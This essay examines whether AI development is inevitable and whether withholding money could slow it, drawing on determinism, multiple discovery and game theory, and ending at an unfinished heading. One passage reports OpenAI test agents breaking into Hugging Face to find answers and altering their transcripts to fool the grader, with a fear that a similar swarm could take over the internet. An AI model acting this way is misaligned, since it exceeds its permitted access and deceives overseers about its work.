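# Is AI Development Inevitable, and Could Withholding Money Slow It?

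## What is being claimed, and what withholding money could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field in which people build machines for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing or programming. Many of those who build, fund or regulate AI say that nobody can stop its development. They are making the inevitability claim, which is that a technology will arrive whatever any person, firm or government decides. But AI developers need many chips, a lot of electricity and many skilled staff, and someone has to pay for them. If the people with the money refused to provide it, would the work stop?

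Investors faced a version of that question in November 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. On 18 November, the day before trading began, a group of researchers and executives published a statement calling the company unsafe. They objected that Anthropic warns of AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control while racing to build them first. One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged would-be investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Anthropic had itself already warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible buyers of its shares, as LBC's *Anthropic warns of 'existential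 risks to humanity' of AI in IPO plans* reported.

Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the sale went ahead and raised a record $81.3 billion. This is weak evidence about whether withholding money could work, because Tegmark made the appeal one day before trading, when the press had already reported the share price, and because a sale can break records and still have lost some buyers. The episode does suggest that warnings alone, including the seller's own, did not deter enough investors to make the sale fail.

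### Why building AI takes money

The argument is mostly about autonomous machines, meaning systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. For instance, a user might ask such a system to fix a bug in a program. The system then opens files, writes code, runs tests and tries again until the tests pass. Mint reports that Claude accounted for more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026. The company told the US securities regulator that each version of the model can help build the next.

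The core of such a system is a model, a very long list of numbers (parameters) that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. To train one, developers start with random numbers, feed in a passage of text and have the model predict the next fragment of a word. They measure the error, adjust every number slightly to reduce it, and repeat this over trillions of fragments. Later they give the model tasks whose results can be checked, and adjust the numbers so that the steps that led to success become more likely.

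Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing or running a model. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for the text-prediction stage of training at six operations per parameter for each fragment of text: about two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. By this rule, a model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion fragments would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 9,500 years to finish, while a hundred thousand such chips working together would take about five weeks. Developers who want a result within a normal business cycle therefore have to buy or rent, house and power enormous numbers of chips, and any hold funders have over the work comes from this need.

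### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who call AI inevitable may mean any of four things:

- The technology is possible. Nothing in nature rules it out.
- Someone will build it eventually.
- Someone will build it soon, within years rather than generations.
- Nobody can change its form. Whoever builds it, the result will be much the same.

A person can accept any of these and reject the next. For example, in a small river town with a ferry but no bridge, a resident may agree that engineers could build one but doubt that anyone ever will, because the ferry is cheap and the town is shrinking. Her neighbour expects a bridge one day, but not in this decade, because the county has no money for it. The ferryman has seen the signed contract and expects the bridge in two years, but he still argues at every council meeting about whether it should carry lorries.

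Steam power is a similar case from history. Hero of Alexandria built a working steam device in antiquity, but well over a thousand years passed before anyone used steam in industry. Steam power was possible in Hero's day, and someone eventually built the engines, but a prediction that they would come soon would have been badly wrong.

Withholding money would affect each of the four claims differently. If AI is possible, refusing to fund it cannot make it impossible. To defeat the claim that someone will build AI eventually, funders everywhere would have to refuse indefinitely, with no substitute funder, meaning someone who pays for the work after the first funder withdraws. Funders could much more easily defeat the claim that AI will come soon, because it depends on chips that somebody has to pay for in the next few years. Funders who cannot prevent AI may still be able to influence its form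 by choosing which kind to pay for. Good evidence that AI is possible therefore does not show that cutting its funding is pointless, since funding could still affect whether AI is built, when, and in what form.

### Technological determinism

The inevitability claim draws on an older idea, technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Determinism combines a claim about how technology develops with a claim about how it affects society, and one can be true without the other. Only the claim about development bears directly on whether refusing money could stop a technology from being developed.

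The French sociologist Jacques Ellul held both in an extreme form. He wrote about "technique", meaning every rational method for getting results efficiently, in offices and schools as much as in factories. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) wrote of the technical world that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided", denying both that anyone can stop technology and that anyone can change its form. Part of his argument was that when people try to control technique, they use more of it, such as new machines to manage the old ones or technical studies of what human beings need, and so enlarge the thing they meant to control. This has some force against remedies that add machinery, but it is harder to see how it applies to a legislature or a bank that declines to pay.

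The American economist Robert Heilbroner was more careful. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), he asked separately whether technology advances in a fixed order and whether it then imposes a particular kind of society. He gave a qualified yes to the first question. He thought the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill along "one and only one grand avenue of advance", but he presented this as a plausible hypothesis and said he had no proof. On the second question, he recommended "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James, meaning that machines strongly influence how people organise work but other causes matter too.

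Two of Heilbroner's qualifications concern money. People can make complex machines only after they have accumulated enough capital to support specialised industries, and the fields in which technology advances depend partly on the "rewards, inducements, and incentives" that a society offers. So although he argues that inventions come in a fixed order, he leaves open when they come and much of the direction technology takes.

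Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, asked what was left of determinism once its exaggerations were gone. In its strongest sense, according to Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the doctrine rests on two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. Few thinkers have defended both outright, because nobody can isolate one cause of social change from all the others. Both hypotheses are also about effects. A society could be thoroughly shaped by its machines and still have chosen which ones to pay for. (Winner's title refers to the belief that technology as a whole has slipped out of human control, which is a different matter from a single machine that works unsupervised.)

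Winner preferred the term "technological drift", in which people choose a device and then live with consequences that nobody chose. His example is the Skolts of northern Finland, who took up snowmobiles to herd reindeer. The annual roundup became much faster, but the herds shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant animals. Many families could not afford the machines and gave up herding, and a highly egalitarian community very quickly became unequal. Drift leaves funders more room to act than Ellul's account did, since people do decide at the start whether to buy a technology, though they may not know what will follow from it.

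In a separate essay, *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, Winner called the idea that technology develops solely from an internal dynamic "naive" determinism. He saw wisdom in the opposite view, that what matters is the social and economic system around a device, but did not fully accept it. Most scholars of technology have since moved towards social explanations. The historian G. Pascal Zachary argues in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) that public figures have not. His main example is a 2025 video in which the US senator Bernie Sanders describes AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. The remedies Zachary cites from the video, including a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the wealthy, would help people live with AI but do not address the decision to build it.

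### Ways of withholding money

Withholding funding here means any refusal of money intended to slow a technology. Legislatures, agencies, investors, lenders and donors can all do it, and the methods differ in what they take away.

| Measure | Who can take it | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a public programme | Legislatures, agencies | Grants and contracts from public funds |
| Attaching conditions to grants | Agencies, donors | Money for work that breaks the conditions |
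| Removing tax breaks | Legislatures | A discount; the work can continue at a higher price |
| Refusing to invest or lend | Investors, banks | New cash for chips, buildings and salaries |
| Divesting | Current holders of shares or bonds | No cash directly |

Divesting means selling shares or bonds that one already owns. A company receives money when it issues new shares but neither gains nor loses any when one investor later sells them to another, so an investor who wants to deprive a developer of cash does better to refuse new shares than to sell old ones. Divestment can still hurt the company if enough holders sell to push the share price down. The company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and the shares it pays its staff are worth less. But a lower price also attracts buyers who do not share the sellers' worries, and their purchases limit the fall.

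Investors also withdraw money for reasons unrelated to slowing AI. Several large pension funds hold a smaller proportion of American shares than global indices do, according to Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*, a Croatian report on a Financial Times survey. The British People's Pension had cut American shares to about 49% of its main global share portfolio, from 53% at the end of the previous year, compared with roughly 64% in a leading world index. The funds said they did not object to AI itself but worried that prices were high and that a handful of technology companies had come to dominate the market. Such ordinary caution about losses does not count as withholding funding in the sense used here.

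The motive for withholding money matters because it affects whether the money comes back. An investor who leaves for fear of losses has every reason to return when the outlook improves. UA.News' *Пенсионные фонды имеют до $706,6 млрд в акциях ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Fortune article, reports that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026, a period in which its chief executive suddenly resigned, and rose 31% after the board reinstated him. Someone who refuses on principle would stay out whatever the outlook. The motive makes no difference to a developer that has run short of cash, and a general loss of confidence could conceivably slow AI more than any campaign. But that would be little evidence of whether people could cause such a slowdown deliberately or sustain it.

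Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of exit an investor has made. According to UA.News, CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, held about 76.4 million Nvidia shares at the end of 2025 and 46.1 million six months later, but outsiders cannot tell from those figures alone why it sold.

### Halt, delay and redirect

A funding cut may have no effect. If it has one, it can halt the work permanently, delay it so that the technology arrives later, or redirect it so that the technology takes another form.

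A claim that a funding cut "stopped" a technology is incomplete unless the speaker says where and for how long. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts, in which any copy of a component fits any copy of the product, appeared first in France and then independently in England. It did not take hold in either country, which Heilbroner attributed to a lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and high wages made it attractive. A French official could have called the project dead, but worldwide, the lack of support caused at most a delay and a change of country.

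Delay is also hard to measure, because one has to estimate when the technology would have arrived with the money in place, and nobody can observe that date. Redirection is easier to see, and conditions on grants are the most direct way to cause it. For example, a science agency could stop funding autonomous machines and offer the same researchers money for software that helps doctors read scans. The researchers and their skills would stay in AI. A cut can also redirect work in unwelcome ways, for instance if a developer who loses public grants turns to a military sponsor and stops publishing.

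People who want to restrict funding do not all need the same result. Someone who believes that autonomous machines should never exist needs a halt in every country. Someone who objects only to machines acting without supervision could be satisfied with redirection. A delay is enough for those who want safety research to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave that reason when he said in September 2026 that the AI industry should slow down, LBC reported. His company was raising money to build the machines at the time, and the share sale came two months later.

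## The view that technology follows a fixed path of discovery

The founders of Mechanize, an American start-up that wants to automate every job in the economy, think that refusing to support a technology can at most delay it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning one technology or promoting another, but the water still reaches the valley floor. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, including machines that replace human workers altogether, in roughly the same order whatever anyone now chooses. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

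### How the argument runs

Their argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. They call this structure a "tech tree", a term from strategy games, where each invention unlocks others. One attempt to chart the real tree, described in the magazine Asterisk, so far includes over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections. Some of the links are surprising. Weather forecasting, for instance, required the telegraph, because news by land or sea travelled more slowly than the weather.

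Few people dispute this step, but it doesn't establish when each invention will arrive, and neither does Heilbroner's fixed order of inventions. Craftsmen were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, according to Asterisk. To predict dates from a fixed order, Mechanize's founders need to show that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist.

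Their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium with an electric current. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937, reportedly a month apart. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US patent office for nearly identical telephones.

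The founders also argue that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, money, the number zero and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. But convergence can be very slow. Scribes in Mesopotamia were writing about two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica. Many people who want to delay AI would be satisfied if a funding cut held it up for about 20 years.

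The last step in the argument is that bans fail. Catholic monarchies censored printers but did not contain Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years as the software spread online. But in each of these cases people could copy what was banned fairly cheaply once they had seen it, whereas someone who learns how to train a frontier model still has to pay for the chips.

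### Multiple discovery

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made the most careful study of simultaneous invention. He called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples" and those that only one person makes "singletons". In 1922, long before Merton's study, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of simultaneous invention. In one case, at least six men had separately put electric motors on railways. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Kelly (2010) quotes this passage approvingly in *Convergence*.

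Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so singletons, which only one person makes, are the cases that need special explanation. Part of his evidence was the work of Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century English scientist who left many findings unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that other people later made the same discoveries independently. You On AI Field Guide's *Multiple Discovery in Science* reports that Merton documented more than 260 cases.

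A list of multiples, however long, cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made (singletons) and those that somebody could have made but nobody did. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) cites critics who object that the theory does not account for singletons. Independent discoveries can also be decades apart. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev built a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and American companies reinvented it in 1962. The later inventors might have arrived on the same date without Losev's work, but the 35-year gap hardly suggests that inventions appear as soon as they can.

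Merton called discoveries inevitable only under certain conditions, one of which concerns money. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that they become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Nobody knows how many investigators are enough, because historians seldom know how many people tried to solve a problem and failed. Merton warned that if funders reduced their support to one grant or very few, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

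Suppose each team working on a problem has a 5% chance of solving it in a given decade, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* teams succeeds is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Teams at work | Chance that someone succeeds within the decade | Chance that two or more do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 96% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |

With 100 teams, the discovery looks inevitable, and more than one team will probably make it independently. Dropping half the teams barely changes the outcome, which is a good reason to doubt that a partial boycott would do much. If funders drop nine in ten, the problem will more likely than not remain unsolved at the end of the decade. But ten teams working for fifty years would have the same 92% chance as fifty teams working for ten years. In this example, even a severe cut only delays the discovery unless the last teams lose their money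 too.

The numbers are invented, and the assumption that teams are independent is doubtful, because inventors who have never met may still depend on the same source of money. Bell and Gray both came to the telephone from trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. If Bell had given up in 1875, Gray would very likely have produced a telephone anyway. It is much less clear that either would have done so in 1876 without a telegraph business to sell to. Jet engines also had backers. An aircraft manufacturer funded von Ohain's work, and private investors funded Whittle's. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor was needed, but we can learn little from it about whether the inventors could have done without the funding and institutions behind them, because those were present in nearly every case on the lists.

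### Did GPT-4 arrive on schedule?

Barnett and colleagues apply their claim about timing to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model of that level first became available around 2020. The two-year gap fits the view that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place, though this is a single case and the starting date is an estimate.

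The estimate is also weaker as an argument against a funding cut because it is based on Nvidia's revenue, which is what customers paid. The compute existed in 2020 because people had been buying chips for years, so this prerequisite was itself a result of spending. In Mechanize's favor, many of those customers were buying graphics cards for video games, so some of the necessary technology would have accumulated even without AI investors. That would be harder to argue about the much larger clusters that developers now buy specifically for AI.

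In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago argues that the AI industry itself resulted from choices that other people could have made differently. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI models that each serve one person, so he also has a commercial interest in the answer. He points out that Google published the transformer, the design now used in most language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no financial return, and most of its staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general-purpose AI forward by decades. He cannot show that, and Merton would presumably have expected another laboratory to find something like the transformer before long. But the donations are a clear case of people paying for AI before it made commercial sense.

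The position of Mechanize's founders depends on money affecting when a technology arrives. They say that people can hasten full automation, and they end their essay by advertising for software engineers. If extra engineers and the money to pay them can make a technology arrive sooner, taking them away should, other things being equal, delay it.

### Would history repeat itself?

Kevin Kelly, the writer who quoted the electric railroad passage, believes that the broad course of technology is inevitable, but he concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving it would require rerunning history. On his blog, The Technium, he also distinguishes between inventing a technology once and adopting it widely. He says some tinkerer will eventually build almost anything, including jetpacks, but few inventions catch on. This is plausible for jetpacks, but a frontier model costs far more than a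 tinkerer can afford, so even the first one needs the sort of backing that most inventions need only for mass production.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, weighs the evidence on path dependence, or how far the starting point determines where technology ends up. He finds several reasons to think path dependence is strong. Small-scale cases that resemble a rerun of history turn out noticeably different. Most new technologies combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. The 1,550 entries in the chart described above would make about 1.2 million pairs and over 600 million sets of three. Inventors explore these possibilities haphazardly, and a technology that gets an early lead, often by luck, tends to attract more users and investment.

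Clancy also gives reasons why different paths might lead to the same technologies. The useful combinations may be a small share of the total, people can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes, and inventors can look ahead in a way that biological evolution cannot. He concludes that people can probably have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major ones would turn up eventually in some form. If he is right, funders have considerable influence over when AI arrives and what it is like, but much less over whether it arrives at all.

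Some economic models suggest a stronger kind of inevitability. In these models, people combine the objects around them more or less at random and keep whatever is useful. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that growth is then slow for a very long time before becoming very fast, so an industrial revolution has to happen somewhere, possibly regardless of local institutions. Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, criticises one such model for leaving out the inventors and entrepreneurs who bring about breakthroughs. Even if the models are right about the past, they describe what happens if tinkering continues, and they do not predict when growth will speed up.

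Drago's main historical counterexample is the wheel. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on children's toys, and the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but nobody there used wheels for transport. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry loads on their backs. This is a real problem for the claim that societies must adopt the one efficient solution, but less of one for the claim that they make the same discoveries, since Mesoamericans invented the wheel independently and just made no sustained effort to develop it into a cart.

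### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a precise long-run version of this idea, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* traces the idea from that work to his better-known book *Superintelligence* (2014).

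The conjecture is conditional, so anyone who uses it to argue that AI will arrive must also argue that development efforts will continue. If all such efforts ended for lack of money, the condition would be false and the conjecture would imply nothing about what happened next. But a funding cut aimed only at AI would leave the condition true, because the rest of science would go on. Bostrom expects people to obtain even a neglected capability eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. With AI, for example, chips made for other purposes might become so cheap that a small group could afford to train a powerful model.

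So the conjecture gives a reason to doubt that cutting AI funding alone could stop AI permanently, but not that a cut could delay it. Bostrom says that directing research funding one way rather than another might bring some capabilities sooner. He also sets no time limit, so a capability that arrived three hundred years late would still fit the conjecture.

Bostrom did not claim to have proved it. As he notes, it would be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop however long people tried. It would also be false if people could develop some important technology but never did, even though science continued. Advocates of a permanent halt to AI need something like this second case to be true.

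### Nuclear power, cloning and substitutes

Nuclear power and human cloning seem to be technologies that people could have developed further but chose not to. Mechanize's founders have an answer to each example. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams could do the same job at a similar price. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI, because nothing else came close to their power and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

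I find it persuasive that people give up a technology more easily when something else works nearly as well. Drago replies that whether a substitute exists depends partly on what people pay for. Renewable energy was once too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but governments subsidised it and investors supported it while it was unprofitable, and it is now competitive on cost. Because this example involves adding money, it does not show that withholding money works, but it does suggest that the lack of a substitute today may be a reason to fund one.

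Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. They argue that even a fully developed technique would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. This is reasonable, but confident predictions about cloning have a poor record. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls a magazine cover from March 1998 that showed a child with the words "I was born in 1999. I am a clone".

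Drago objects that with exceptions like these, nothing could count against the thesis. If people develop a technology, it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if they do not, the advantage must have been too small or too slow. The objection is partly fair. The thesis could be tested, since one can often judge in advance whether a technology would bring quick military or economic gains. But Mechanize's founders do not say how large the advantage must be, or how long people must refuse a technology before the refusal counts against the thesis.

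For AI, the obvious candidate for a substitute is software that assists workers without replacing them. The founders reply that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago thinks assistive tools could keep up for a long time, partly because they have more customers and so improve faster, and he would supplement them with powerful systems built for narrow tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. He admits that he cannot guarantee they would keep up. If the founders are right about the robots, a country that refused to build them would be at a serious disadvantage, but only if another country built them. Their case then depends on how rivals would behave, which cannot be inferred from the order in which people make discoveries.

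## The view that rivals will build it anyway

Mechanize's founders need a rival country to complete their argument, while many people in the AI industry start theirs with a rival. According to the replacement argument, if one company or country stops building AI, another will take its place and the technology will still be built. The argument doesn't assume that inventions come in a fixed order, but it requires at least one rival that is willing and able to continue and is not far behind.

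Anthropic has used the argument to explain why it exists. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the company calling its strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company gave a similar reason for the change, based on what would happen if one developer paused alone.

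### Amodei's case in January 2026

Dario Amodei made the argument at greatest length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the method for building powerful systems is simple, since they almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computation. If one company declined to build them, others would do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement. He thought AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, or arguably since people learned to control fire.

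The remark about fire concerns whether AI arrives eventually, not whether it arrives this decade. For timing, the important words are "nearly as fast". If the leading developer is six months ahead of the next and drops out, the frontier moves back by up to six months. If the second developer also stops, the delay grows by its lead over the third. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. So one company's exit might delay AI by months, and a delay of years would need many exits.

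Amodei's January essay also describes a way to slow AI down. He wanted democratic countries to deny authoritarian ones advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thought would hold those countries back for a few years. The democracies could then use part of their lead to build more carefully. He called the result a "slight moderation" in AI development, and said in a footnote that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work".

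This is a significant concession, because although Amodei doubts that rivals will stop voluntarily, he believes that outsiders can slow them by withholding something they need to buy. It is less clear that withholding money would work as well as withholding chips, since a developer may find it easier to replace an investor than a chip supplier. Still, the essay does not support the idea that a shortage of inputs would leave AI development unaffected.

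The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in the Guardian in July 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, is not inevitable. The replacement argument is at least partly compatible with this view, because it explains the arrival of AI by what companies and governments expect of one another, and those expectations can change.

### The argument as a game

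Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to build a powerful AI system or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. They could be companies or countries. The numbers are invented scores for how good each outcome is for them.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A builds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

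If B restrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by restraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by restraining. Building is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both build and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by restraining together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this case the replacement argument is correct about each developer's choice, but the resulting race is worse for both than an agreement to restrain that they could rely on.

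The payoff of 4 is right only if winning is safe. Suppose a lone builder might lose control of its system, so that building alone is worth only 2. If B restrains, A now does better to restrain too, by 3 to 2. If B builds, A should still build. Let *p* be the chance that B restrains. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is more than one half. Mutual restraint and a race can now both last, because in either case neither side gains by changing course alone.

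An AI disaster would presumably also hurt the side that held back. We can account for this by subtracting 2 from every payoff in the original table where at least one side builds. A lone builder again gets 2, the side that restrained gets −2, and two racing developers get −1 each. The threshold is still one half. If B is going to build, A bears the danger from B's system either way, so that danger cannot affect A's decision. A has a reason to stop only if stopping would prevent some harm. It could do so even if B builds, provided a second builder would make disaster much more likely, for example by pushing both sides to skip tests. If that added danger is large enough, A should stop even though B continues.

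Both sides also need to see the danger, so convincing one's own government is not enough. If B still values building alone at 4, B will build, and A, knowing this, should build too.

Restraint is harder with more developers. If A has seven rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all seven do is only 48%. There may be fewer developers than that at the frontier. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in September 2026 that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated it. An agreement between two companies is easier to imagine, though it would last only until others caught up.

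Real developers also make this choice repeatedly, can partly observe one another, and can slow down without stopping. Reliable inspection would help because it would give each side evidence about *p*.

### What changed by September

Eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

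His other reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on hacking tasks. Its agents, or autonomous programs, communicated through a shared software repository. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because they expected to find some of the answers there. They also altered their activity transcripts to trick the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

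He also thought that extra time had become more useful. When people called for a pause in 2023, the models were so weak that studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, researchers could learn a great deal from the current models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In the game, this lowers the value of building alone and raises the value of restraining together.

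Amodei did not give up the replacement argument. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He did not mean that they should halt training or technical progress. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
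2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with some way of verifying that each side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step does not directly slow anything, but it could make a later promise to slow down believable. The steps that would limit the whole industry's pace depend on rivals joining in, as the replacement argument implies.

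### How rivals and governments replied

The heads of several competing companies agreed with Amodei within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access, and said companies could start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction and promoted his own proposal for an industry standards body.

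Such statements are easy to make, so they should raise estimates of *p* only slightly. Altman also said he would put off OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). This is better evidence, because delaying the sale also delays the money it would raise.

President Donald Trump refused to slow down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The speaker of the House of Representatives also warned of losing to China. But Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, called Amodei's steps "pretty sensible", The Business Times reported in *‘Whoever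 wins AI wins’*.

Trump and Amodei both want America to stay ahead, and they disagree mainly about the payoff from building alone. If the danger is a hoax, that payoff is 4, and restraint makes no sense whatever China does. Evidence that the machines are dangerous might change the mind of someone who holds this view, but more evidence that China would cooperate should not.

The Chinese government was suspicious for a different reason. Amodei had warned of a Chinese lead in AI and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia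 Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power.

Lee's question raises a real difficulty with Amodei's plan. Chip controls might let American companies slow down for a few years without Chinese consent. But they also give Chinese leaders reason to see the slowdown as a way for America to win, which makes them less likely to restrain their own developers. A short slowdown could still work, but a long one would probably need Chinese cooperation, which the controls discourage.

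### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, told the worried companies to "go ahead" and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected they wanted to avoid being sued for damage their products might cause. He is right that a company can delay its own training run without a new law. His reply is a less convincing answer to the replacement argument, because it does not address what happens if a less cautious rival takes the lead.

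Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, objected that the dominant companies were asking to bend competition rules and dictate terms to everyone else, and called them a cartel. The American Conservative similarly argued that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wanted. An agreement to slow down could both protect the leaders' profits and reduce danger. The suspicion of self-interest is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the terms, but it does not show that slowing down is a mistake.

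Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, made that case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can do their job at a company's invitation. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sit inside some banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. AI companies advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators on ordinary salaries would soon want to work for the company they were checking. Industry-level pay would have to come from the same funders who had invested in the company.

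Karpf rejects inevitability altogether. He thinks emerging technologies develop in whatever direction the money is, and that regulation can change that direction. His view leaves less room for the replacement argument than Amodei's does, because a law that makes reckless development unprofitable also applies to any rival that takes over. But the law only applies within its jurisdiction, and an American regulator cannot fine a laboratory in China.

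### What companies had done by December

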